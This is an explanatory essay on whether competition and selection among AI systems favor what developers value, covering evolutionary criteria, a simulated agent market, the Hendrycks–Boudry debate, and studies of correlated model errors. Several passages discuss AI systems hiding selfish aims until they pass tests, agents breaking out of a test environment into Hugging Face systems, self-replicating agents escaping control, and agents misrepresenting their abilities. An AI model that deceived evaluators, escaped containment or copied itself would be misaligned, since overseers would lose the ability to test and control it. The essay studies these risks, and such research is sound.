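# When competition among AI systems selects for what their developers value

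## What selection is, and what it would mean for it to track developer values

Selection is a process in which some variants contribute more than others to the next generation, so their traits become more common. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, and economists have long applied it to firms, some of which grow while others go bankrupt. It also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because developers make many versions of AI systems, keep some and build new systems from those. A variant here can be a behaviour, a checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training), an agent running on a particular set of instructions, a released model or a whole company.

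Some people expect this process to favour the AI systems that their makers want. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon, a physicist who favours faster AI development, said that "the market will exhibit caution" because companies and consumers act out of self-interest and will not put capital into things that harm them. A milder view, limited to safety, is that customers will pay for the safety they need as they use AI for more critical work. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says there is some truth in this, but that markets take time to adapt and the technical work also takes time, while AI moves quickly. A post on the blog Cold Takes raises a separate concern that training makes AI systems behave more safely only as far as people can tell.

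Hendrycks (2023) made the opposite prediction in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that the ruthless systems will survive competition. Both camps assume that selection acts on AI systems, but they disagree about which traits it favors.

### Three requirements for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970), and these are the usual starting point for defining selection. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

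Suppose a company trains five versions of an assistant from the same underlying model, tries them on users for a month, and builds its next assistant from the one users rate highest.

- Variation: the five versions answer differently. One is brief, one is chatty, one often admits that it does not know. If all five gave the same answers, the trial would have nothing to sort.
- Differences in fitness: the winner supplies the starting point for the next assistant and the other four supply nothing. If the company drew lots instead, one version would still win, but no trait would have helped it.
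- Heredity: the next assistant starts from the winner's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour), so it resembles the winner more than it resembles the losers. If the company threw everything away and started afresh, the result of the trial would leave no trace.

Fitness here means how much a variant contributes to the next generation, for whatever reason. It doesn't measure quality, and it depends on the environment. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA strands copied themselves. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the ordinary strain doubled every 4.1 minutes and a mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Similarly, an assistant that outcompetes its rivals among programmers may lose to them among schoolchildren.

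Heredity does not require genes. Lewontin specified no mechanism and expressly allowed cultural inheritance, so weights, training data, instructions and training recipes all count as heritable. A lineage is a series of systems in which later ones inherit such things from earlier ones. The philosopher David Hull used "lineage" for the entities that evolve as a result of selection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*.

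Lewontin required fitness itself to be heritable, but Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed that this requirement is too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer brings any advantage by then. In the company's case, brevity can win the trial and spread to every later version. It has then evolved, even though it no longer distinguishes one version from another. Parents and offspring also don't need to resemble each other closely. If the other requirements are met, it is enough that they resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of different generations do.

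Godfrey-Smith also did not require variation to be random, so engineers who design each new version deliberately are still supplying variation. Nor did he separate natural from artificial selection, a distinction he considered of no theoretical importance within biology, so the company's trial counts even though people run it. The requirements are therefore easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, call them minimal criteria and point out that a process can satisfy them and still differ a good deal from evolution in the wild.

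### Why the requirements do not settle the direction

An experiment with AI agents shows how little follows from the three requirements alone. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of twenty agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was an altered copy of one from the five most profitable survivors.

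In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they charged agents one unit for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote and did not penalise errors. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market with token charges, because agents that wrote less also worked through fewer steps.

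Both markets had variation, differences in fitness and heredity, but they produced opposite populations. We can infer little about real markets from either result, since Pilgrim and colleagues chose a simple task and deliberately picked two traits, length and accuracy, that they already knew were correlated. But the experiment is enough to refute any argument that concludes, from selection alone, that AI systems will become good or that they will become ruthless.

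The same study included a third condition with no payments, in which two agents chosen at random left each round and were replaced by altered copies of random survivors. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs that change was not statistically significant, though Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the model rewriting the prompts tended to make them more thorough. Lineages also died out, with an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages left by the last round, compared with 5.1 in the market with fines and 1.3 in the market with token charges. So neither a shift in how AI systems behave nor the disappearance of most of the early ones proves by itself that the losers were worse at anything.

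### Four further conditions

Competition will leave the systems that developers want only if more is true than Lewontin required. His principles hold with only two variants, and even when nothing dies out. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster becomes the more common one. He also did not restrict why a variant does well. The claim about AI needs four stronger conditions. They come from evolutionary biology, the economics of market selection and AI safety research, not from one author's theory.

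1. Many variants compete, and they really differ. Without this, the contest may contain no system that behaves as its developer would wish, and the winner is merely the best of a poor field.
2. The weaker variants go. A variant has to lose resources or copies until it no longer influences later generations, which is what elimination means here. Without this, a badly behaved system can live on beside a better one and pass on its data or its habits.
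3. No coalitions distort the contest. Each variant has to succeed on its own merits, without help from some rivals or harm from others. Where this fails, a system with the right allies can beat a better one.
4. Fitness tracks what developers value. The traits that help a system spread have to be the ones its developer wants, or at least rise and fall with them. Where this fails, a large field, strict removal and a fair contest only bring the wrong trait to dominance sooner.

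In the market with token charges, the fourth condition fails while the others nearly hold. Twenty agents competed at a time, removal was firm, and the agents had no contact with each other. If the owner of that arithmetic service wanted correct answers, selection moved steadily away from them.

### What "developer values" means

"Developer values" can refer to three things that often differ: how a developer would, on reflection, want its systems to behave, what the developer actually rewards, and what is good for the public.

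In the example of the company with five assistants, the staff may want an assistant that admits when it does not know. But the company rewards high user ratings, and users may rate a confident wrong answer higher than an admission of ignorance. The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the staff value. Matching a developer's values is also different from serving the public interest. A developer could sincerely decide, on reflection, that its assistant should keep people subscribed for as long as possible, and an assistant that did this perfectly would match its developer's values while doing its users no good.

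Here, "developer values" means what the developer would endorse on reflection. If it meant whatever the developer rewards, the optimistic claim that selection tracks developer values would be true by definition wherever the developer does the selecting, since the winning systems are the ones that score best in the developer's trial. If it meant the public good, we could not easily tell a failure of selection from a developer with bad aims. The definition is hard to apply to a company, whose founders, safety staff and investors may want different things, and nobody can directly observe what they would agree on after reflection. Published statements of intended behaviour are some evidence, as is a decision to withdraw a popular model because of how it behaves.

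Some published work uses a different standard. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calls an AI system aligned if it uses some of its own resources to provide a service to humans, and self-directed if it puts all its resources into its own replication. This definition of alignment is closer to the public good than to any particular developer's wishes, so the paper's results apply here only where a developer wants what benefits people. The paper also distinguishes behaviour that benefits people from behaviour that merely satisfies an evaluation, which matters on any of the three readings.

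### Three settings

AI systems come under selection in at least three places, and the variants, the inheritance and the removal differ in each.

| Setting | What varies | What passes to the next generation | Who or what removes the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Behaviours, checkpoints, whole training runs | Weights, and the data and recipes behind them | The training algorithm, and the staff who choose which checkpoint to keep |
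| Deployment | Released models and agents with different instructions | More running copies; outputs and user data that help to train successors | Users and buyers who leave, and developers who retire a model |
| Rivalry between laboratories | Companies and their ways of building AI | Methods, staff and products that rivals hire or imitate | Customers, investors and bankruptcy |

Running a popular model on more machines copies it directly. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs. Lo and Zhao list both deployment and distillation among the ways AI lineages replicate. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that, for now, people decide which systems receive computing power and hence which lineages grow.

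Heredity is weakest in the rivalry between companies. A failed laboratory's best ideas may survive at the competitor that beat it, and a successful laboratory may borrow heavily from others. Boudry and Friederich argue that when improvements pass so freely between lineages, the lines of descent tangle and natural selection weakens. A company's failure therefore doesn't show that its way of training models has disappeared.

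### Selection and adaptation

Pressure can also change a variant without replacing it. For example, a company whose assistant is losing users can retrain it to behave differently instead of retiring it. This is adaptation, whereas selection changes the shares of variants in a population while the variants themselves stay the same. Individual learning could not explain the change that Pilgrim and colleagues found, because their agents had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them how payment worked. The same paper describes a contrasting study by Ying and colleagues, in which individual agents bidding for contracts did change, rewriting their own instructions and coming to misrepresent their abilities.

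Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion to their work on coexistence, compare the two processes in one model. Every member of a lineage takes action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. In each generation the environment rewards *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability 1 − *p*; those who took the rewarded action leave *m* offspring and the rest leave none. The lineage's expected growth, in logarithms, is

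log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that always takes the likelier action dies out the first time the other one pays. The growth that a lineage loses by having some other *f* is

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)),

a quantity that Lo and Zhao call growth regret. It falls to zero only when behaviour fits the environment exactly.

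If *f* never changes within a lineage, the population can improve only as better lineages outgrow worse ones. If *p* is 0.8, a lineage with *f* = 0.8 has a log growth rate about 0.19 higher per generation than one with *f* = 0.5, so the ratio of the better lineage to the worse one rises by a factor of about 1.2 in a typical generation. Starting from 1% of the population, the better lineage needs about 24 generations to reach half. Starting from one in a million, it needs about 72. Lo and Zhao prove that under selection alone the wait can be arbitrarily long if the right behaviour is rare at the start. Learning removes this dependence on the starting share, because individuals move their own *f* towards *p* and pass on what they have learned. When learning is effective enough, agents that also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best improve even faster.

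Ordinary model training looks more like adaptation than selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) interprets it as selection in which the random starting weights supply the variation and gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, strengthens useful patterns and weakens the others. But training adds no new variation to what is already there, so the cycle does not repeat as it does in evolution. It is simpler to say that training changes one set of weights. Selection in the full sense occurs when developers compare several checkpoints or runs and build on one of them.

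Search and selection correct errors differently. An agent that searches for improvements relies on whatever evaluates them, and Lo and Zhao show that when the target is wrongly specified, more search only makes the agent converge faster on the wrong behaviour while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. In their model, however, the outcome is the number of offspring, so selection moves the population toward whatever makes a lineage grow. A developer benefits from this only if growth depends on the behaviour the developer wanted.

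## Who decides which systems are copied: breeding and open competition

For now, people mostly decide which lineages of AI systems grow, by choosing which checkpoint to build on and which model to run on more machines. This is called breeding, because people set the criteria for what gets copied. In open competition, survival and copying depend instead on success in an environment that nobody designed as a test. Wild animals live under open competition, and so would an AI system that copied itself from computer to computer without anyone's permission.

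The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the difference between breeding and open competition decides the outcome. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that evolution alone does not make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Hendrycks thinks the difference matters little, because competition leaves the people in charge little choice.

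### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. Together with the supporting steps from the rest of his paper, these two claims give his argument four premises.

1. AI development meets Lewontin's requirements.
2. Competition makes selection intense.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits.
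4. The choices people make under competitive pressure count as natural selection.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Few people dispute that AI development meets Lewontin's requirements. Hendrycks points out that even a system trained from scratch inherits designs and datasets from its predecessors.

He expects selection to be intense because different users need different agents, and because many generations of AI systems could pass within one human generation. He thinks companies and countries that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose to those that hand them over. Anyone who expects weak selection must therefore argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones or that they will hardly compete. His historical evidence begins with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using explicit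 rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to deep learning, which produced more capable and more general systems that people understood less well. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when it expects not to be caught, so it does better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. The example depends on crime being profitable after fines and lost customers, but not on biology.

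Hendrycks also calls an AI system selfish if it puts people out of work by automating their tasks, or if it is so charming that its users would object to its deletion. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming. A developer might knowingly want a system that is selfish in this sense.

Hendrycks presents the premise about human choices in an appendix, where he argues that developers have formal power over their systems but often have to use it to stay competitive. He says we can easily interpret selecting an AI system to make it more competitive as natural selection, and that on this view nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith supports him on how to classify this kind of selection.

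The conclusion depends on premise 4. Dog breeding also involves variation, heredity and intense selection, yet breeders produce docile dogs. Hendrycks supports the link between selection and selfishness largely with wild species, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs and cuckoos that leave their eggs for other birds to raise. Those examples are relevant to AI only if developers under pressure end up copying the kinds of system that would have spread without human choice. If the premise merely classifies human choices as natural selection, we can accept it, but we can't infer from it what developers will choose. If it means that competition overrides what developers want, it supports the conclusion, but it is then a claim about how much freedom companies have, which requires evidence from markets rather than from wild species.

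### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between these two meanings. They say he starts from Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent does the choosing. They separate the two meanings using a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*.

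Godfrey-Smith placed evolving populations in an abstract space with several dimensions. At one end are the paradigm cases, in which selection can build complex adaptations, and elsewhere are marginal cases that meet the minimal definition only partly or in an odd way. Boudry and Friederich list four of his dimensions:

- Fidelity of copying: offspring must closely resemble their parents, but with enough errors to supply new variants.
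- Smoothness of the fitness landscape: imagine every possible design as a point on a map, with height showing how well it does. On a smooth slope, small changes bring small gains or losses, and a population can climb step by step. On jagged ground, a small change may ruin a good design.
- Reproductive specialisation: in many animals only eggs and sperm pass anything on, while skin and muscle cells die with the body.
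- Dependence on intrinsic features: a variant may do well because of its own characteristics or because of an accident, such as where it happened to be.

Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but have no source of new variation. Empires are another, because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing.

Boudry and Friederich then describe three ways in which AI development differs from the paradigm cases. Improvements pass freely between lineages. Developers can replace a whole design at once, whereas a biological population mostly changes in small steps. Developers also partly understand what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which results to keep.

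The first two differences make AI development less like evolution in the wild, but they do not make the resulting systems more docile. A harmful trait can pass between companies as easily as a useful one, and a redesign can make a system better or worse. The reassuring conclusion depends on foresight, which Boudry and Friederich call the most important dimension. They also think foresight matters more in choosing among variants than in producing them. A breeder who waits for random mutations, for example, can still get gentle dogs by letting only the gentle ones breed.

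### The comparison with domestication

Biologists most often identify domestic animals by whether humans control their reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. House cats pass only in part, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems pass easily, because people decide what to build and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

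When humans control selection, it can favor the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat deceitful or domineering AI systems similarly. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that systems will multiply if they serve people slightly better and die out if they don't do what people want.

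But breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". They claim only that the direction of selection depends on what the breeders want.

Not all biologists define domestication by human control of reproduction. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic species emerged from a wider variety of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. We can still ask who decides which AI systems are copied, however domestication is defined. But if Lord, Larson and colleagues are right, the history of domestic animals is weaker evidence for what deliberate control achieves, because such control may have played little part in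 domesticating some species.

Boudry and Friederich also dispute the claim that competition overrides what developers want. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Airlines publish their safety records, and a serious failure can ruin them. The security lapses revealed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

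These cases show that competition does not always make a technology more dangerous. But they come from heavily regulated industries, so we can learn little from them about competition without regulation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the cases depend on regulation, and that AI is harder to regulate for two reasons. AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators cannot easily list the ways it might fail, and engineers understand much less about how it works inside.

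An AI system that already has selfish aims may also understand what its developers are selecting for and hide those aims until it has passed the tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. They add that in a truly Darwinian process, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't help a developer whose system acquired bad aims in some other way, such as from flawed training, and then passed the tests.

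### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher revived the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. These correspond to what this section calls breeding and open competition.

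Ecosystem scenarios already exist in the laboratory. In Tierra, a simulation that Müller and colleagues cite, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites appeared, then parasites of those parasites. Tierra's researchers kept the programs inside a closed environment.

Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are moving closer to such a scenario. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write an altered version and tests the result on programming tasks. The agents also get better at modifying agents this way. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose those tasks and that success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring. On that description, the process is still breeding, however little the designers intervene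 in each round.

#### Whether breeding for intelligence weakens control

The strongest objection to the domestication analogy is that farmers bred for traits that don't help an organism escape, such as milk yield in cattle and cob size in maize. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system to deceive people or escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts the thousands of years of breeding that made animals easier to control with selection for intelligence, which could make AI systems harder to control.

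Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which after decades of improvement play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program's skill is useless outside chess, while a model that is good at finding flaws in software may find them in the software that confines it. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers raised the incident in the comments on Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*. Those agents came from breeding and had no history of blind selection, so the break-in shows that containment can fail even while people still decide which systems to copy. It does not show that AI systems have evolved a drive to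 reproduce.

#### Whether breeders can see what they are selecting

Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in the same journal, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it that July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because developers will inevitably judge a complex system by its observable behaviour ("phenotypic" evaluation), and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

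Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of missing it. If the model then holds a million conversations a day, its developer should expect about one disaster daily.

Boudry replied that breeders chose dogs by their appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. So breeding can succeed without understanding the underlying biology. But a flaw in a popular model is present in every running copy, so it can do harm in many more places than one dangerous dog can.

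The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in the style of the human writing they learned from. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more descendants when it fools a bird, but he argues that deceiving people has no effect on a deployed model's future propagation. This claim is too strong, because in the example of the company with five assistants, a version that wins high ratings with confident falsehoods leaves more descendants, even if it has no selfish intentions.

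#### What the parties agree on

All the parties accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's requirements and regard blind selection among self-copying AI systems as dangerous. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He also expects some to get out eventually, by accident or because someone releases them, and agrees that they would be hard to eradicate. Every incomplete attempt would leave the copies best able to evade it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

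They differ over how close this is and what would follow. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies already amounts to natural selection. Müller and colleagues don't go that far, but they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves and conclude that regulators should act now. They want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Boudry expects a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

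They also disagree about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a threat of serious or irreversible damage justifies cost-effective action before the science is certain. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He cites governments that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. His objection is stronger against broad limits on AI development than against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he supports such a ban.

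### Hard cases

A company may choose every checkpoint itself and still go bankrupt if its customers leave. Its selection of checkpoints is breeding. Selection among companies is closer to open competition, because customers choose deliberately but nobody decides which companies should survive. The deciding factor is how much the company can refuse its customers and still stay in business.

Suppose an AI company's staff dislike a version of their assistant that would raise revenue by 5%. If the company is comfortably profitable, it can turn that version down. If it is losing money and a rival is about to release something similar, turning it down may put the company out of business, and the rival's approach will spread anyway. Boudry and Friederich's account fits the profitable company, and Hendrycks's fits the struggling one. The same company could move from one position to the other within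 a year, depending on its funding and how close its rivals are.

Boudry sees signs that companies have room to choose. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who reports that newer models score better on alignment tests and that the pressure to release models has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools. This is some evidence against a simple race to the bottom. However, a test score is only a proxy for alignment, and developers who select for it may get systems that do well on the test without being aligned.

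Breeders who select dogs for flat faces can end up with dogs that struggle to breathe, even though they control every mating and none of them wants that result, because the two traits are correlated. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and they mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A company that breeds its assistants for high ratings can likewise get traits it doesn't want. Controlling copying prevents open competition, but it does not guarantee that selection favors what developers value.

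Models with open weights are harder to classify as a case of breeding or of open competition. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can download, alter and share them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Even if a company selects for docility, later users may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel adds that a model's dependence on people does not prevent natural selection, because the traits and patterns of weights that make a model attractive to copy are the ones that get copied.

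Boudry replies that selection is still breeding when many people do it. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of people. He argues that varied tastes among breeders make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type.

Selection is still breeding as long as a person chooses each copy. But when the people who download a model make that choice, the developer is no longer the breeder, and its values no longer guide the selection. Having many breeders doesn't guarantee variety. If most of them prefer versions that refuse fewer requests, thousands of independent choices will push the model toward refusing less.

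Open competition would begin when copies spread without anyone choosing them, for example if an agent earned money, rented a server and installed itself there. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but warn that regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. For open-weight models, regulators could set a threshold for the share of running copies that no person decided to start.

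## The first condition: many variants that really differ

Competition can only select variants that exist. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that competition cannot select a profit-maximising firm if no firm maximises profits. They quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the competitors loaf. Likewise, if all five versions of the company's assistant bluff when they do not know an answer, the trial will select a version that bluffs, however many users take part. Adding a sixth version helps only if it behaves differently from the other five.

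### How similarity shrinks a field

Suppose a developer picks the best of several candidates, and each candidate's quality follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If the qualities are independent, the best of 10 averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.51. If every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.8 in quality, the best of 10 averages only about 0.69, and the best of 100 about 1.12.

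To see why, write the quality of candidate *i* as

√*ρ* · *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *E*ᵢ,

where *ρ* is the correlation, *Z* is a component that all the candidates share and *E*ᵢ is the candidate's own component. *Z* and the *E*ᵢ are independent and standard normal. *Z* is the same for everyone, so the best candidate is simply the one with the largest *E*ᵢ. *Z* averages zero, which gives

expected best of *n* = √(1 − *ρ*) × expected best of *n* independent candidates.

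With *ρ* = 0.8, the multiplier is about 0.45. A hundred such candidates are worth slightly less than five independent ones, and the developer would need about 2,000 to match ten independent ones.

The shared component can also be bad. If *Z* is one standard deviation below its mean, every candidate loses 0.89, and the best of 10 averages −0.21. One random candidate from an ordinary field would be better on average.

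Researchers who combine the votes of several models use a related measure, the effective number of variants:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is now the average correlation between the models' errors. It estimates how many independent voters would give an equally reliable average. With *ρ* = 0.8 it never exceeds 1.25, however many models vote. That understates what a large field is worth to a developer who picks a winner, because picking requires only one good variant while voting requires a good average.

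### How alike current models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

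Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. The models tended to reject the same people, so about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' rankings had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. The three models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their effective number was about 1.4. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so using different companies' models made little difference.

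In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families had an effective number of about 2.2 on one language task. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

People make correlated errors too, but their errors are apparently less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Question difficulty doesn't explain most of the similarity between models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, the average correlation between frontier models stayed at about 0.47 on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

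Some useful variation remains. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model, while the best single model got 90.5% right. A developer who copies just the best model loses the correct answers that only other models gave.

These studies mostly measure errors of fact or judgement, which are only indirect evidence about whether models share undesirable aims. The most direct evidence comes from 300 comparisons in a safety dataset that Hossain and colleagues also used. On these comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

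#### Similar answers to open questions

Models also resemble each other when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, reports that models of different families and sizes often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their metaphors appeared to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

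Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. In their own sample of 15 models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river, but the rest used many rarer metaphors rather than forming a second large group. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ more. Against a stricter baseline, some convergence remained, but less than the original study suggested. Neither study has a human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

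Rare answers matter for selection because a breeder can start from one unusual variant. But many of the rare metaphors came from models that listed several options. Of the answers that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river.

Variety of wording or meaning may also be a poor guide to whether models fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the outputs of 38 models in pairs to measure how similarly two models construct their text, since texts with common patterns compress better together. After a correction for chance, the pairs with the least similar patterns had about half as much shared failure on other tasks as the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning were almost unrelated to shared failure. The link with text patterns is modest, but it suggests that a developer can't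 judge how independently two models will fail by checking whether their answers mean different things.

### Why models resemble each other

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company, used the same architecture or were similar in size. The characteristics they examined, together with accuracy, explained between 34% and 62% of the variation across their three datasets.

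The rest has several plausible causes. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models can learn the same mistakes. Distillation can pass one model's mistakes to another company's model. Laboratories also copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. Only a few companies build frontier models, so one company's decision about training can affect a large share of the field. These studies do not establish how much each cause contributes.

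Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and the average correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. So GRPO alone probably does not explain why frontier models are so similar, although it might have a different effect on larger models.

Selection can reduce variety further. In the simulated market with token charges, almost all the founding lineages died out. A developer who always builds on the current winner may therefore have few alternatives if that winner later turns out to have a serious fault.

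Keeping dissimilar models can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

### How misaligned systems can still serve a user

Differences between variants can help a user even when no variant is good. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a user who can choose among several misaligned systems does nearly as well as a user with a perfectly aligned one.

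They give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems about treatments. Each system prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its own company's drugs. Each drug has only one maker, so favouring one company's drugs means disfavouring another's. If all the relevant companies take part, averaging the systems' aims cancels out the favouritism and leaves the doctor's aim.

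#### The convex hull condition

The theorem requires the user's utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the user wants them, to lie approximately within the convex hull of the systems' utility functions. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a filled triangle.

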